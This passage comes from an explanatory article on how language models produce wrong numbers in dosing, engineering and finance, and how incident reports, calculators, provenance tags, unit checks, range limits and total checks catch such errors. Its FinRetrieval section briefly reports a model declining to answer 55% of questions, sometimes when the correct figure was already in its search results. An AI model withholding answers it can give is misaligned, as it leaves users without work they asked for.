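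An error is much harder to trace to a chatbot when an engineer has copied the chatbot's formula into a spreadsheet. Suppose the invented steel beam from the engineering tests sags because its designer divided by 12 instead of 8. The designer may have remembered the wrong formula, reused an old spreadsheet or copied a model's answer, and the drawing will look the same in each case. AI will appear in an incident report only if someone asks how the designer got the number and the designer remembers, or admits it.

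Confidentiality also removes some detail. CROSS, a British scheme that collects reports on structural safety, publishes them without details that would identify the people or the project. This makes engineers more willing to describe their mistakes, which is well worth the loss. But readers can't ask the person who wrote a report which software did the calculation.

### Why a count is not an error rate

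An error has to pass through several stages before it becomes an incident report. Someone must notice it, decide to report it, and connect it with the model. The number of reports is roughly

reports = uses × error rate × share noticed × share reported × share traced to the model

Nobody can work out the error rate from the number of reports alone, because the other four values are unknown. Two hypothetical products show how misleading the count can be.

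| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Doses stated | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong doses | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Noticed | 500 | 100 |
| Reported | 50 | 10 |
| Traced to the model | 20 | 4 |

Product B is wrong ten times as often as Product A but has a fifth as many reports, partly because A's users notice half of its errors and B's users notice a tenth. A hospital's incident count may therefore rise after it introduces careful checks, even as its patients become safer.

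The number of uses is the easiest of the missing values to find, but published totals usually don't separate out the relevant uses. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026), a post by a health-data company, cites OpenEvidence's own figure of nearly 27 million clinical consultations in April 2026. If one in a hundred concerned a dose, doctors received about 270,000 dose answers that month. If only one error among them was published, the error rate could be very low, or there could be thousands of unreported mistakes.

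*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, cites a 2025 figure of 40 million people using ChatGPT for health advice. Cara mentions dozens of lawsuits over harm that chatbots allegedly caused. Dividing the lawsuits by the users would not give a meaningful rate, because the lawsuits involve several companies and cover suicides and murders as well as medication. Also, hardly anyone sues over a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught or that did no lasting harm.

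Hospital incident reports missed many dosing errors before hospitals had language models. In the Canadian research on children's medication, staff had a reporting system but reported only a small fraction of the large dosing errors in the charts. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot at home may not know that it was wrong, let alone where to report it.

Press coverage distorts the picture further. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, correctly groups five reports on the bromide poisoning under one incident, since counting each report would count one patient five times. But the case attracted attention partly because bromism is now rare. A model that makes an ordinary 30% dosing error every day is unlikely to appear in the database, even if those errors do more harm in total.

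Incident reports are good evidence of which errors are possible, and one well-documented case is enough to justify adding a test for that error. To estimate how often the error occurs, an organisation has to check every output, as CNET did, or a random sample if there are too many. The sample must include answers that nobody complained about.

### What a useful report contains

A report is most useful when someone else can reconstruct the error from it. The example below completes the invented case of the child's paracetamol, in which a model assumed the syrup was the weaker of two strengths. It is not dosing advice.

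| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The hospital's letter-drafting tool, with the model name and version from its log, and the date |
| Prompt | The full request and any standing instructions from the hospital |
| Inputs | Weight 18 kg, from the admission chart; no syrup strength supplied |
| Output | "Give 11.25 ml" |
| True value | 5.4 ml of the 250 mg in 5 ml syrup at home |
| Origin of the number | Calculated correctly from an assumed strength of 120 mg in 5 ml |
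| Detection | A parent compared the letter with the bottle before the first dose |
| Consequence | None; the hospital corrected the letter |

An incident report needs to cite a separate source for the true value, such as the page and edition of a dosing reference, because the person reporting can also be wrong, as the graders of the physics test were at first. It also helps to state the size of the error in practical terms, which here means a double dose.

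People filling in an incident report have to guess the origin of the wrong number more often than any other field. If the log doesn't settle it, they should write "unknown" or list the possibilities, since a confident guess can send someone to fix the wrong part of the system. A reviewer can narrow down the origin by changing or removing an input and rerunning the model, if the same version is still available. Whoever finds the error has to save the original output straight away, because a later version of the model may give a different answer.

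An incident report on a long conversation should include the earlier messages in which the user described symptoms or the model gave a warning, as well as the last question and answer. Wan's chats were largely in Chinese, so English readers rely on translations. A report on a case like hers should keep the original wording beside the translation. Medical details should go only to people who need them, and a published version can leave out the user's name and still keep the dose.

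Near misses belong in the same file as injuries. A parent who read the bottle avoided giving a double dose after an AI-drafted letter stated the wrong syrup strength, but the next family may trust the letter. If the hospital also records how many letters the tool drafted that month, it can check the syrup strength in a random sample of them to look for other errors.

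## Taking inputs from sources and calculating with tools

The paracetamol letter went wrong because a model wrote a volume before anyone had given it the syrup's strength. In a safer design, the model reads the request and drafts the wording, while ordinary software fetches the data, does the arithmetic and inserts the result.

A kidney calculation shows how this works. Doctors often adjust doses by creatinine clearance, an estimate of how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of a waste product each minute. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, use the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood. For men, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives

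(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8 = 25.2 ml per minute

A system can produce this number in five steps.

1. The system lists the inputs that the formula needs, which are age, sex, weight, height and creatinine. This list comes from the formula's documentation, so a weight that the doctor forgot to mention shows up as an empty field.
2. It fetches each input from a named source and stores the unit and date with it. If it picked up a creatinine of 0.9 from before the man fell ill, the clearance would come out at 39.3.
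3. It selects the formula from a set that the hospital has approved. The choice includes the version, since some versions replace the actual weight of a heavy patient with an adjusted one.
4. It runs the formula in code.
5. The model writes a placeholder where the number belongs, and the software replaces it with the result. The model never retypes the digits.

### Getting the inputs

A model can search the web for an input or request it from a structured database, which stores each value by company, measure and period. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same 500 questions, each asking for one figure from a company's reports. These are the shares of correct answers with the models' reasoning turned on.

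| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

Claude's gap of 71 points exaggerates the benefit of a database. Its search tool returned only short extracts, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. Claude also gave no answer to 55% of the questions, sometimes when the right figure was already in its search results. The gaps of about 20 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are better estimates of the benefit, but they may still be too high. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and they drew every question from it, so it always contained the answer. A firm whose questions fall outside a database's coverage would gain less.

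The database also introduced a new kind of error, requests for the wrong period, which accounted for 29 of the best configuration's 46 wrong answers. One question concerned the year that ended in March 2023. Daloopa labels that year 2022, after the year it began, but the agent requested 2023 and received real revenue for the wrong twelve months. In other cases, the database stored an annual total under the fourth quarter, or a forecast under the date it was announced. Among companies outside the United States, accuracy was 95.8% for those with a December year-end and 64.7% for those with a March one, although the March group had only 17 questions. Kim and Huang recommend describing these conventions in the tool's instructions. A database could also return the first and last day of the period with every value, so that software could compare them with the dates in the question.

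Good records of the inputs make such errors much easier to find. In *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), finance experts wrote 123 research questions and documented the evidence behind each answer. They recorded the source document and the exact place in it, the period, unit and currency, the definition of the measure, which parts of a company the figure covers, and the version of the data. For figures that change, they added the publication date and the date someone looked them up.

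One of their questions shows why the record should include the definition. It asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all social media advertising revenue in the United States. Dividing the sum of four quarterly figures, $85.278 billion, by the market total, $117.70 billion, correctly gives 72.45%, which matches the answer key. But the first figure includes Canada and the second doesn't, so quoting 72.45% as Meta's share of the US market would overstate that share.

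Wang and colleagues gave 15 models web search, a page reader and the programming language Python. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most whole tasks, meeting every requirement on 88 of the 123 questions. All 15 models scored 5 to 22 points lower on calculating and presenting the answer than on finding the raw figures. A missing input also makes the calculation that depends on it fail, so the lower scores don't necessarily reflect bad calculation. Still, access to Python was not enough to produce dependable answers.

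Of the 1,150 correct answers that Wang and colleagues could separate from their evidence, 201 lacked part of the support the question required. The share ranged from 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 35% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The grader, another language model, saw only the final response, so some models may have found the evidence but left it out. Software can avoid this omission by taking the provenance (the record that ties a number to its source or calculation) from the log of pages and queries instead of relying on the model to write it down.

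### Fixed calculators and code written by a model

OpenMedCalc, published in 2023, was an early demonstration that giving a language model outside calculators reduces its errors in medical calculations. In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) took the same approach with 11 popular medical calculators. They programmed each one by hand from its published formula, and GPT-4o chose the calculator and filled in its inputs. They compared this chatbot with GPT-4o alone in two simulated conversations of 50 messages, one in full sentences and one in medical shorthand, and ran each conversation five times.

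| Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, full sentences | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| Correct replies, shorthand | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| Wrong calculation, full sentences | 16.8% | 0% |
| Wrong calculation, shorthand | 18.0% | 2.4% |

The chatbot with calculators also had documentation for each calculator, which probably explains part of the rise in correct replies. The fall in wrong calculations is more clearly due to the calculators themselves. All the remaining wrong calculations involved a score for the risk of a blood clot in the lung, where GPT-4o misread the shorthand and entered the wrong inputs. But with only 50 different messages in each conversation, a true rate of several percent could still produce a result of 0%. The better chatbot cost two to six times as much per message as GPT-4o alone, but still less than four cents.

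The medical reference site MDCalc offers more than 200 calculators, and writing that many by hand is slow. Models are also worse at picking the right tool from a longer list, and OpenAI advises developers to offer no more than about 20 at a time. *AgentMD* describes a system that built 2,164 calculators from medical papers automatically. The system predicted patients' risks correctly 87.7% of the time, against 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. But the calculators' accuracy in quality checks was reported only as above 85%. If one in ten were faulty, more than 200 would give wrong results without showing an error.

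Zhong and colleagues measured how much the quality of such code matters, using a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, the calculation test based on patients' notes. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the task and had it read 1,100 notes. In one run it also gave the final answer. In the others it only extracted the inputs, and a calculator written by GPT-5.5 computed the answer.

| Calculator | Accuracy when given the correct inputs | Final accuracy on the notes |
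|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5's code, with no lookup or testing | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5's code, after lookup, testing and repair | 94.9% | 86.7% |

Untested code was less than four points better than no code. The larger gain came from having GPT-5.5 look up each rule, run its calculator on eight examples with known answers, and correct the mistakes in up to four rounds. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the lookup from the effect of the testing. But the tax programs in *Law And Order* improved greatly after debugging, which suggests that testing alone can matter a lot.

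Testing a calculator on eight random examples can still miss errors. One of the finished calculators converts doses between steroids. Its code checks whether the drug's name contains "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone". Since the second word contains the first, the calculator treats every hydrocortisone dose as cortisone, a weaker drug. For a patient on 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, it gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, but the answer key gives 6.029 mg. Every input was right and the code ran as written, so repeating the calculation would have returned the same underdose. If a fault affects one patient in ten, eight random tests will miss it 43% of the time. The tester should therefore choose examples that cover every drug on the list and every branch in the code.

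Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the 146 remaining errors to wrong inputs and 66 to the calculators. The second number seems slightly too high, because the calculators got only 56 of the 1,100 cases wrong when they received the reference inputs. At least ten of the 66 errors therefore probably began with an input that counted as a match for the reference but wasn't identical to it. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but input errors add up quickly because the average calculator needs six inputs.

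A third option is to have the model write new code for every patient. In a separate evaluation that Zhong and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with Python and scored 86.2%, practically the same as their system. New code can handle questions nobody anticipated, but each answer comes from a program no one has read. A pharmacist can check a stored calculator once and then rely on it for thousands of patients. For routine doses and standard financial ratios, I would choose a stored calculator even if the two scored equally well.

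Engineers already have approved formulas in their design standards. The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance *Calculation models* advises them to ask a model for one formula at a time, with its clause and equation numbers and a definition of every input and output. It then advises them to find the equation in the standard, because models often produce equations that don't exist, and to do the calculation without the model. The guidance supports its claim that language models can't calculate reliably with a June 2025 reply from ChatGPT about its own abilities, which is weak evidence and now out of date. The advice is still sound, because once an engineer has checked the formula for a beam and put it in a spreadsheet, colleagues can reuse it without asking the model again. However, a calculator doesn't determine which method to use, which is one reason it helped so little in the test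 on hypersonic flow.

### Making sure the tool runs

Many systems let the model decide when a calculation needs a tool. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 118 clinical scenarios. The requests resembled a doctor's questions and didn't name the calculators, so each model had to work out which ones applied. The models could search a database of patient records, look up rules on the web and run Python. The last column gives the average share of each model's calculations that were correct.

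| Model | Python runs per scenario | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.93 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.41 | 1.0% |

GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 scenarios and still did almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Llama ran it nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and got almost everything wrong. Zhu and colleagues regard the models' infrequent use of tools as a major weakness, but the number of runs seems to matter less than what goes into them. Llama chose only 12% of the right calculators, so most of its code could not have produced a useful answer. Many medical scores also require only adding a few small whole numbers.

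It is more worrying that the models rarely looked up the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 opened a web page about once in 12 scenarios and otherwise relied on its memory for how each score works. If a model misremembers how many points a patient's age adds, the total will be wrong even though Python adds correctly. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to look up every rule and run code for every calculation, but its share of correct results rose from 3% to only 15%. The training also covered how to plan the work, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

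Even a model that normally uses its tool will sometimes skip it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was close to perfect at adding long numbers, and Bie and colleagues found that its few errors came from either not running any code or copying the code's answer incorrectly. Copying is a bigger risk with sums of up to 100 digits than with a dose. If a model miscopies one digit in 10,000, it will get about 1% of 100-digit answers wrong but only 0.03% of three-digit ones. At that rate, a hospital that issues a million three-digit doses a year would still have 300 wrong numbers, and a placeholder would prevent all of them.

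A system can avoid skipped calculations by always running the calculator for certain fields, as the system built by Zhong and colleagues does. The dose field in a letter, for example, could accept a value only from the calculator's log and stay empty if the log has no entry. This also stops a model from presenting an invented number as a calculated result. Applying the rule to every number is impractical in free conversation, where a model may need to write "three tablets" or "in 2024" without a calculation. A developer therefore has to decide which quantities can cause harm and send those through the calculator every time.

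### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Sometimes a model has to write numbers into its own sentences, for example when it summarises economic data and rounds the figures. Proof-Carrying Numbers, the proposal whose tolerance rules were described earlier, lets the model write the number, then checks it before the reader sees it. Solatorio published the scheme in September 2025 and demonstrated it with a question about Philippine economic growth in 2024.

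1. The model requests the figure from a World Bank database, which returns 5.69201612823412 with the country, the year, the name of the measure and an identifier, 0328. Together these form a claim. The full scheme also stores the unit and details such as the version of the dataset.
2. The software that displays the answer keeps its own copy of the claim.
3. The model writes its reply. Its instructions require it to put each retrieved number inside a tag that carries the claim's identifier.
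4. The display software finds claim 0328 and compares the number in the tag with the stored value, using the matching rule that the developer has set.
5. If they match, the software adds a mark that the reader can open to see the source. If they don't, or if the identifier doesn't exist, it shows a warning.

In the demonstration, the model wrote 5.69 and the rule required an exact match, so the software displayed a warning beside a correctly rounded figure. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted it. Readers who see warnings like this could soon learn to ignore them, so developers need to match the rule to the precision they want on the page.

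A number without a tag gets no mark. It may be right, but the software hasn't compared it with anything. Readers have to learn what a missing mark means, because most software displays checked and unchecked numbers the same way.

The mark is trustworthy because the display software adds it and ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types next to a number. The marks in Kumar and colleagues' chatbot are less trustworthy because GPT-4o itself puts asterisks around the calculator's results and could also put them around a number it made up.

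However, a verified number is only guaranteed to match the stored value under the chosen rule, and that value may be wrong or out of date. The software also doesn't check the sentence around the number. If the model writes that inflation in the Philippines was 5.69% and attaches claim 0328, the number passes even though the claim concerns growth. In a milder example from Solatorio's own demonstration, the model writes that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the returned data describes the figure as a projection. Displaying the measure, place and year beside each mark would help readers notice a mismatch.

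One matching rule needs particular care in finance. It accepts a number that equals the stored value after multiplication by an approved factor, such as a thousand, so "4,200K" can match 4,200,000. Solatorio's definition doesn't require the text to contain "K" or "thousand", so a model that left these out and reported revenue of $4,200 could receive a mark for a figure a thousand times too small. Developers should require "K" or "thousand" in the text, as the rule for approximate numbers already requires "about".

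The scheme doesn't yet cover calculated values. The man's age, weight and creatinine could each carry a mark, but his clearance of 25.2 could not, because no database holds it. Solatorio suggests extending the scheme to results that software can recompute from verified inputs. A developer could do this by having the calculator store each result as a new claim, with its inputs and the formula version.

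The scheme can verify only the numbers that the model tags, so it is unclear how much of a real answer it would cover. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers reasonably often, but gives no rates. There is also no test of whether readers understand the marks. The matching is simple enough to trust, but an organisation should count the untagged numbers in a sample of its own documents before relying on the scheme.

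### Correct code with an assumed input

Suppose the 87-year-old man arrives by ambulance and nobody weighs him. The programmer has set the calculator to replace a missing weight with the ideal weight for the patient's height, to avoid an error message. For a man of 163 cm, that is 59.6 kg. In this invented case, which is not dosing advice, the hospital halves the dose of a certain drug when clearance is below 30 ml per minute.

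| | Weight (kg) | Clearance (ml per minute) | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight assumed from height | 59.6 | 31.3 | Full |
| Actual weight | 48 | 25.2 | Half |

The man gets twice the dose he should, even though the formula is on the approved list, the code is correct, and the software copies the result into the letter accurately. The error is visible only in the record of inputs, where the weight has no source or date.

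The programmer can prevent this by removing the default weight, so that the calculator returns "weight missing". The calculator can also report how much the missing value matters. With the man's age and creatinine, clearance falls below 30 if he weighs less than about 57 kg. If he might weigh anywhere from 45 to 65 kg, a nurse who sees that message knows that a rough guess isn't accurate enough.

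Calculators by themselves do little to stop a model from assuming a value. In Kumar and colleagues' full-sentence conversation, GPT-4o assumed a required input instead of asking for it in 2.4% of replies when working alone and 2.0% with the calculators. The 0% rate of wrong calculations excludes these failures, which the study lists separately. Kumar and colleagues had also set the software to reject any request that left out a necessary input or used the wrong type of value. This check can confirm that a weight is a number, but not that anyone measured it.

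Assumptions are even harder to see in yes-or-no inputs. Zhong and colleagues told their model to leave a missing measurement blank but to enter "no" for any condition that the notes didn't support. The calculator therefore gets the same input for a patient without high cholesterol and one whose notes never mention it. One 47-year-old man with suspected heart trouble was taking atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but his notes didn't mention high cholesterol. The model entered "no", and his score for the risk of a serious heart problem came out as 4 instead of 5. If the form had also offered "unknown", the calculator could have returned both scores, and a doctor could have found out which applied.

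## Checking units, ranges and totals

A calculator returns a precise answer even when someone enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, so a system also needs to check its inputs and outputs. Three kinds of check take little enough computation to run on every answer. A unit check tests whether the units of the inputs combine to give the units expected in the result. A range check tests whether a value lies between preset limits. An identity check tests whether figures that must agree, such as the two sides of a balance sheet, actually do.

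### Carrying units through a formula

In this invented case, which is not dosing advice, a patient who weighs 70 kg needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute. The syringe holds 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, and the pump needs a rate in millilitres per hour:

5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600 = 13.1 ml per hour

A unit check on this calculation has four steps.

1. The software stores each input with its unit.
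2. It applies the formula to the units as well as the numbers. Multiplying by the weight cancels the kilograms, and dividing by the strength cancels the micrograms, which leaves millilitres per minute.
3. If the formula adds, subtracts or compares two quantities, the software checks that they are of the same kind.
4. It compares the final unit with the one the pump needs. If they differ, it converts the result or rejects it.

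A model that omits the factor of 60 for converting minutes to hours will give 0.22 ml per hour, a sixtieth of the correct rate. Checking the units catches the error, because the formula without that factor gives millilitres per minute.

*Decidable By Construction* (2026) illustrates the third step with Newton's second law. A program may subtract mass times acceleration from a force because both are in newtons. If the programmer types velocity instead of acceleration, the software rejects the line before the program runs. Developers don't have to write such checks from scratch. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists free libraries that track units through a calculation, including Pint for Python.

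A weaker version of the check compares only dimensions, meaning the kind of quantity regardless of the size of its unit. Millilitres per minute and millilitres per hour are both volume divided by time, so this version would accept the 0.22. It would also have missed the error that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One program gave the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, and another read the figures as newton seconds, which made the effect look 4.45 times too small.

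Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, notes that the most rigorous mathematical systems for checking units have left out conversions, and presents one that includes them. The system comes with a checker that tests whether a list of declared units is consistent. If the list defines a pound as 0.4536 kg in one place and 4,536 g in another, the checker can find the contradiction, but it will miss a wrong factor that contradicts nothing else in the list.

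Some correct formulas fail a strict unit check because their constants have unstated units. The formula for creatinine clearance, for example, multiplies years by kilograms and divides by milligrams per decilitre, which doesn't give millilitres per minute. For such formulas, the software has to store each input's required unit and convert to it before calculating. The 87-year-old man's creatinine of 1.4 mg per decilitre is 124 micromoles per litre, the unit that many laboratories use. Entering 124 without converting it would give a clearance of 0.3 millilitres per minute instead of 25.2.

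### Errors that keep their units

Suppose a nurse reads 154 from a scale set to pounds and enters it as kilograms. The patient weighs 70 kg, so the calculated rate of 28.9 ml per hour is 2.2 times too high. The units still cancel, so the unit check passes.

A limit on the dose may not help either. If the limit is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the software compares it with the ordered 5, although the patient is getting 11. A 150 kg weight limit would flag this patient but miss someone who weighs 140 lb and is recorded as 140 kg. Comparing the entry with the patient's last recorded weight is a better check, because few adults double their weight between visits. A scale that sends the unit with its reading would prevent the error.

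A unit check cannot catch a wrong factor that has no unit. Torque and energy share a dimension, because each is a force multiplied by a distance. A torque of 50 newton metres does 50 × 2π, or about 314, joules of work in one full turn. A model that leaves out the 2π and answers 50 joules will still pass the check. The beam formula that divides by 12 instead of 8 will also pass, and so will a tenfold error in a dose of 0.0625 mg, because moving the decimal point doesn't change the unit.

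Ratios often have no unit. An operating margin is dollars divided by dollars, so a unit check won't catch a profit taken from the wrong year. Software can still catch a mismatch in scale if it treats thousands and millions of dollars as different units. It would then convert a restructuring cost of $0.5 million to 500 before subtracting it from a profit in thousands.

Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) explain in *AI Buckingham* that dimensional analysis, the theory behind unit checks, shows which combinations of quantities are possible but not which of them matter. In one of their examples, six quantities describe a conducting fluid flowing through a magnetic field. These yield two independent ratios without units, which can be combined in infinitely many ways. The researchers' system needed data from 483 simulations to find that a single ratio that leaves out the magnetic field predicted the flow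 well enough over the range tested.

### Unit checks on model output

Software can check units only if the model shows its formula and inputs. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, write every step in a fixed format that named the operation, the inputs, the result and its unit. Software recalculated each step and discarded it if the unit was wrong or the result was off by more than one part in 100,000. A second model then ranked the remaining steps.

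On science questions, the full system scored 3.6% higher on average than the ranking model without the software filter. In a separate test with 100 longer mathematics problems, ordinary Python code ran without raising an error but followed faulty logic 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the full system. Neither result isolates the effect of the units, because the filter also checked arithmetic and most mathematics problems have no units. The software also relied on another model to extract the inputs from each question, and the extracted list was fully correct only 95.2% of the time.

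The filter can't detect when two values with the same unit are swapped. A car that slows from 30 to 10 metres per second in four seconds has an acceleration of −5 metres per second squared, but swapping the speeds gives +5. To train the ranking model to reject such errors, Zi and colleagues generated 140,000 wrong steps that pass the filter, some with swapped values and others with the wrong formula.

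Unit checks may also catch few errors in ordinary engineering problems. In the test by Gull and colleagues, experts found almost no unit errors among the wrong answers.

Developers can also use unit checks during training. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model to find equations that fit data, and gives no reward for an equation whose dimensions don't match. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model for its answers to physics questions that include pictures. Rewarding only correct answers raised its score from 73.7% to 78.0%. Adding smaller rewards and penalties for units, equations, format and conservation laws brought it to 78.3%, a negligible gain.

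Checks can make a system worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes an agent that split mathematics problems into parts and verified each part with algebra software. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 each time. The agent lost accuracy mostly because it split the problems badly. It is safer to let the model solve the problem its own way and then check the finished formula. This check will rarely raise accuracy by much, but it takes almost no computation and can catch an occasional answer that is wrong by a factor of 60.

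### Soft and hard limits

A range check can use soft or hard limits. When a value is beyond a soft limit, the software warns the user, who can confirm the value and continue. The user can't override a hard limit.

Infusion pumps provide good evidence of which errors limits catch, because many hospitals have used them for years. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (2022), Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues tested soft limits for a neonatal unit in Helsinki. They set each upper limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps with deliberate errors for two imaginary babies.

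| Programmed rate | Cases that triggered an alert |
|---|---|
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 of 32 |
| Five times | 26 of 32 |
| Twice | 12 of 32 |
| The rate for a different drug | 24 of 98 |

None of the 32 correct rates triggered an alert. The limits missed many of the smaller errors because usual doses vary. For the painkiller fentanyl, the usual dose was 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour and the limit was 2.2. Doubling a dose of 2 triggers an alert, but a dose of 0.5 must be multiplied by more than 4.4 to trigger one. The test also had no lower limits, so a pump running at a sixtieth of the right rate would not have triggered an alert.

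To catch smaller errors, the software has to compare the rate with the patient's own order. Kuitunen and colleagues recommend connecting the pump to the electronic record, so that the ordered rate goes straight to the pump and a nurse only confirms it.

Older evidence also suggests that limits alone miss most errors. The study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The survey team estimated that pumps with limits but no link to other systems would have prevented only one of these errors.

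However, the errors that hard limits do stop can be very serious. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined more than 370,000 infusion starts. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts, about one in 2,300, including doses 7 to 29 times the maximum.

Engineers can take many limits from design codes or physical laws. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that lists every breach of a code with the actual value, the limit and the excess. For the invented steel beam, the system would list a value of 250 N/mm², a limit of 235 N/mm² and an excess of 15 N/mm², which is more useful to an engineer than the word "failed" alone.

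Physical laws can also limit ratios, and unit checks can't test those limits. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) uses a language model to check answers for impossible values, such as a negative mass or a heat engine that exceeds the theoretical maximum efficiency. For an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin, that maximum is 1 − 300/600 = 50%. An ordinary program can apply this rule and would reject an answer of 62% every time.

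### Alerts that people override

A soft limit protects the patient only if someone acts on the warning. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of the alerts that warned of a large change from the current rate.

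Hard limits accounted for 68% of the cases the study counts as "good catches", and soft limits for 19%. This doesn't show that hard limits found more real errors, because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch and its data can't show whether the original setting was wrong. All its authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. About 4% of the infusions ran in a basic mode without the drug limits, so even a hard limit works only if staff can't easily avoid it.

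Prescribing software has the same problem. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 82 to 96.8% of dose alerts. Reviewers judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of these overrides appropriate. The figures imply that doctors wrongly dismissed about a tenth of all dose alerts in one intensive-care study and more than half in another. One reason doctors gave for overriding an alert was that it depended on a weight missing from the patient's record.

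High override rates aren't inevitable. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a Saudi study of 46,212 medication alerts, doctors overrode only 22 to 29%, although warnings about the maximum single dose were among the most common. This suggests that system design and local habits affect override rates, though a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the alerts were right.

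*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software that makes prescribers look again at an out-of-range dose by requiring them to type it a second time before the order can proceed. The software's developers chose retyping over asking for a reason because a doctor can have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the dose.

If a system that uses a language model requires a number to be retyped, a person should retype it, since the model can repeat its own error. The software also should not simply ask the model for a value within the limits, because the model may lower a dose until it passes and never find the incorrect patient weight that caused the alert.

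### Totals and rounding

The lines of a table must add up to its total, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the supports of a beam must carry the whole load. Software tests such an identity by calculating both sides and flagging any difference that exceeds a tolerance.

In the fictional income statement, changing the costs from 8,450 to 8,540 makes revenue minus costs 90 lower than the stated operating profit. Bookkeepers know that a gap divisible by 9 often means someone has swapped two neighbouring digits, as with the 4 and 5 here.

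The allowance is necessary because published figures are rounded. If a table has n lines and a total, all rounded to the same unit u, the largest gap that rounding can cause is

(n + 1) × u ÷ 2

If nine lines and their total are each rounded to the nearest million dollars, rounding alone can make the sum of the lines differ from the stated total by up to 10 × $0.5 million = $5 million. For example, if each line is really $10.4 million, the table shows nine lines of $10 million, which add up to $90 million, but the true total of $93.6 million appears as $94 million. The gap is $4 million even though every figure is rounded correctly. A gap of $5 million can occur only if the company rounds exact halves in different directions. Nine lines of $10.5 million that round up to $11 million add up to $99 million, while their total of $94.5 million may round down to $94 million.

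This allowance, like the worst-case rule for stacked spacers, covers a rare combination. If the parts after the decimal point are evenly spread, the gaps in correct nine-line tables are distributed roughly as follows.

| Gap between the lines and the total | Share of correct tables |
|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 57% |
| At least 2 million | 8% |
| At least 3 million | 0.3% |

A check that requires exact agreement would therefore flag more than half of all correct tables. A sensible compromise is to have a person look at gaps of 3 million or more and to reject anything above 5 million. Smaller errors will still get through, so software should use the unrounded figures if the company's database has them.

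A tolerance set as a percentage of the total can be large enough to hide many errors. The 15 rules that Panda tested on altered financial statements caught about 53% of the errors at a tolerance of 0.01%, but 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%.

Even with the tightest tolerance, a rule can catch errors only in the figures it includes. The 15 rules caught every broken link between two statements, such as a net profit that differed between the income and cash flow statements, but they caught only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of inconsistencies between years. Adding rules for totals whose lines are not all shown would bring back the false alarms described earlier.

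Identities also miss errors that affect both sides equally. A table that a model misreads as being in millions still adds up, and so does a 2024 column labelled 2025. Some identities hold only because of how someone produced the data. When a company didn't report total liabilities, Panda's software calculated them by subtracting equity from assets. A balance sheet completed this way always balances, even if the equity figure is too low, because the liabilities will be too high by the same amount.

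### Which errors each check catches

The pump figures in this table come from the Helsinki test. An assumed syrup strength passes all three checks because it has a valid unit, lies in the normal range and agrees with the calculation.

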